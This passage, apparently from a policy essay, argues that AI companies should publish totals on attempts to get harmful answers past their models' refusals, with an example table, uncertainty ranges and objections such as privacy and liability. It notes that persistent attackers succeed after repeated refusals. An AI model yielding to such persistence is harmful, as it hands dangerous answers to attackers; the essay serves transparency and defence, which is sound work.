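| How the company found the attacks | Search for known prompts, plus expert review of a weighted sample; analysts found 18 of 20 planted attacks |
| Denominators | 169 attempts, 130 sessions, 100 people |
| Unit of the main figure | People on this service: 22% |
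| Tries before success or exit | 8 people succeeded on the first try and 14 later; 76 left after one refusal; 2 failed ten times |
| Later activity | None of the 76 returned within 30 days, as far as the company could tell; activity elsewhere unknown |
| Grading | 10 complete answers, 6 partial, 4 useless, 2 harmless; written rules and the grader's error rates attached |
| Uncertainty | 15% to 31% from chance alone; 22% to 98% if the 76 had continued |

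The two ranges in the last row have different causes. One comes from chance and would narrow if the company counted more attackers, just as more failed attempts would have made Google's "handful" more informative. The other comes from uncertainty about the people who left, and it would stay just as wide with more attackers if three quarters of them still quit after one refusal.

The range that allows for chance counts each attacker as one observation. Treating all 169 attempts as independent would make the result look more precise than it is, because we learn less from ten attempts by one attacker than from one attempt by each of ten attackers.

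Clark and colleagues recommend that medical researchers always report when and why participants drop out. A company seldom knows why an attacker left, but it usually knows when, and it can separate attackers who chose to leave from those whose accounts it closed. Otherwise, an attacker who was quickly banned would look the same in the data as one who gave up.

A report of selected cases, such as Anthropic's, can still help people who defend computer networks. Anthropic could add a short table of totals without changing how it chooses or describes the cases.

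### Reasons to withhold the figures

Privacy is the most obvious reason for a company not to share its data, and it is why Piet and colleagues had to simulate attacks. But a company can publish a table of totals without releasing any conversations. It can leave out very small numbers, which might identify someone, and let an outside auditor check the calculations on the company's premises.

A company may also worry that what it publishes will help attackers. If it announced that people who kept trying succeeded on one try in five, some attackers would learn that persistence works. Details of how it detects attacks would help them even more. The company could publish overall rates without naming techniques, much as GAO published the results of its tests but not the prompts. It could also wait until it had replaced the model, but by then customers and lawmakers would be reading about a model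 that few people still use.

A company that searches thoroughly for successful attacks will find more than a rival that barely looks, so it can look worse if journalists compare the two counts directly. Reporting the share of planted attacks each company found would help readers see how thoroughly it had searched. This would work best if all the large companies used the same definitions and published at the same time, so that none had to go first.

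Companies know how many attempts they identified, how they identified them and how many accounts were involved. Some may object that any rate would be misleading because they can't know the true number of attackers. But publishing those numbers with wide ranges would mislead readers less than saying that attackers failed without saying how many tried.

The hardest objection to publishing the figures is that they could damage the company. A count of successful attacks may attract lawsuits, new regulation or customer complaints, and a voluntary standard gives a company little reason to accept that risk when its competitors don't. A legal requirement would remove the disadvantage of publishing alone. But it would also give companies a reason to search less carefully for attacks, so it would have to cover how they search as well as how many attacks they find.
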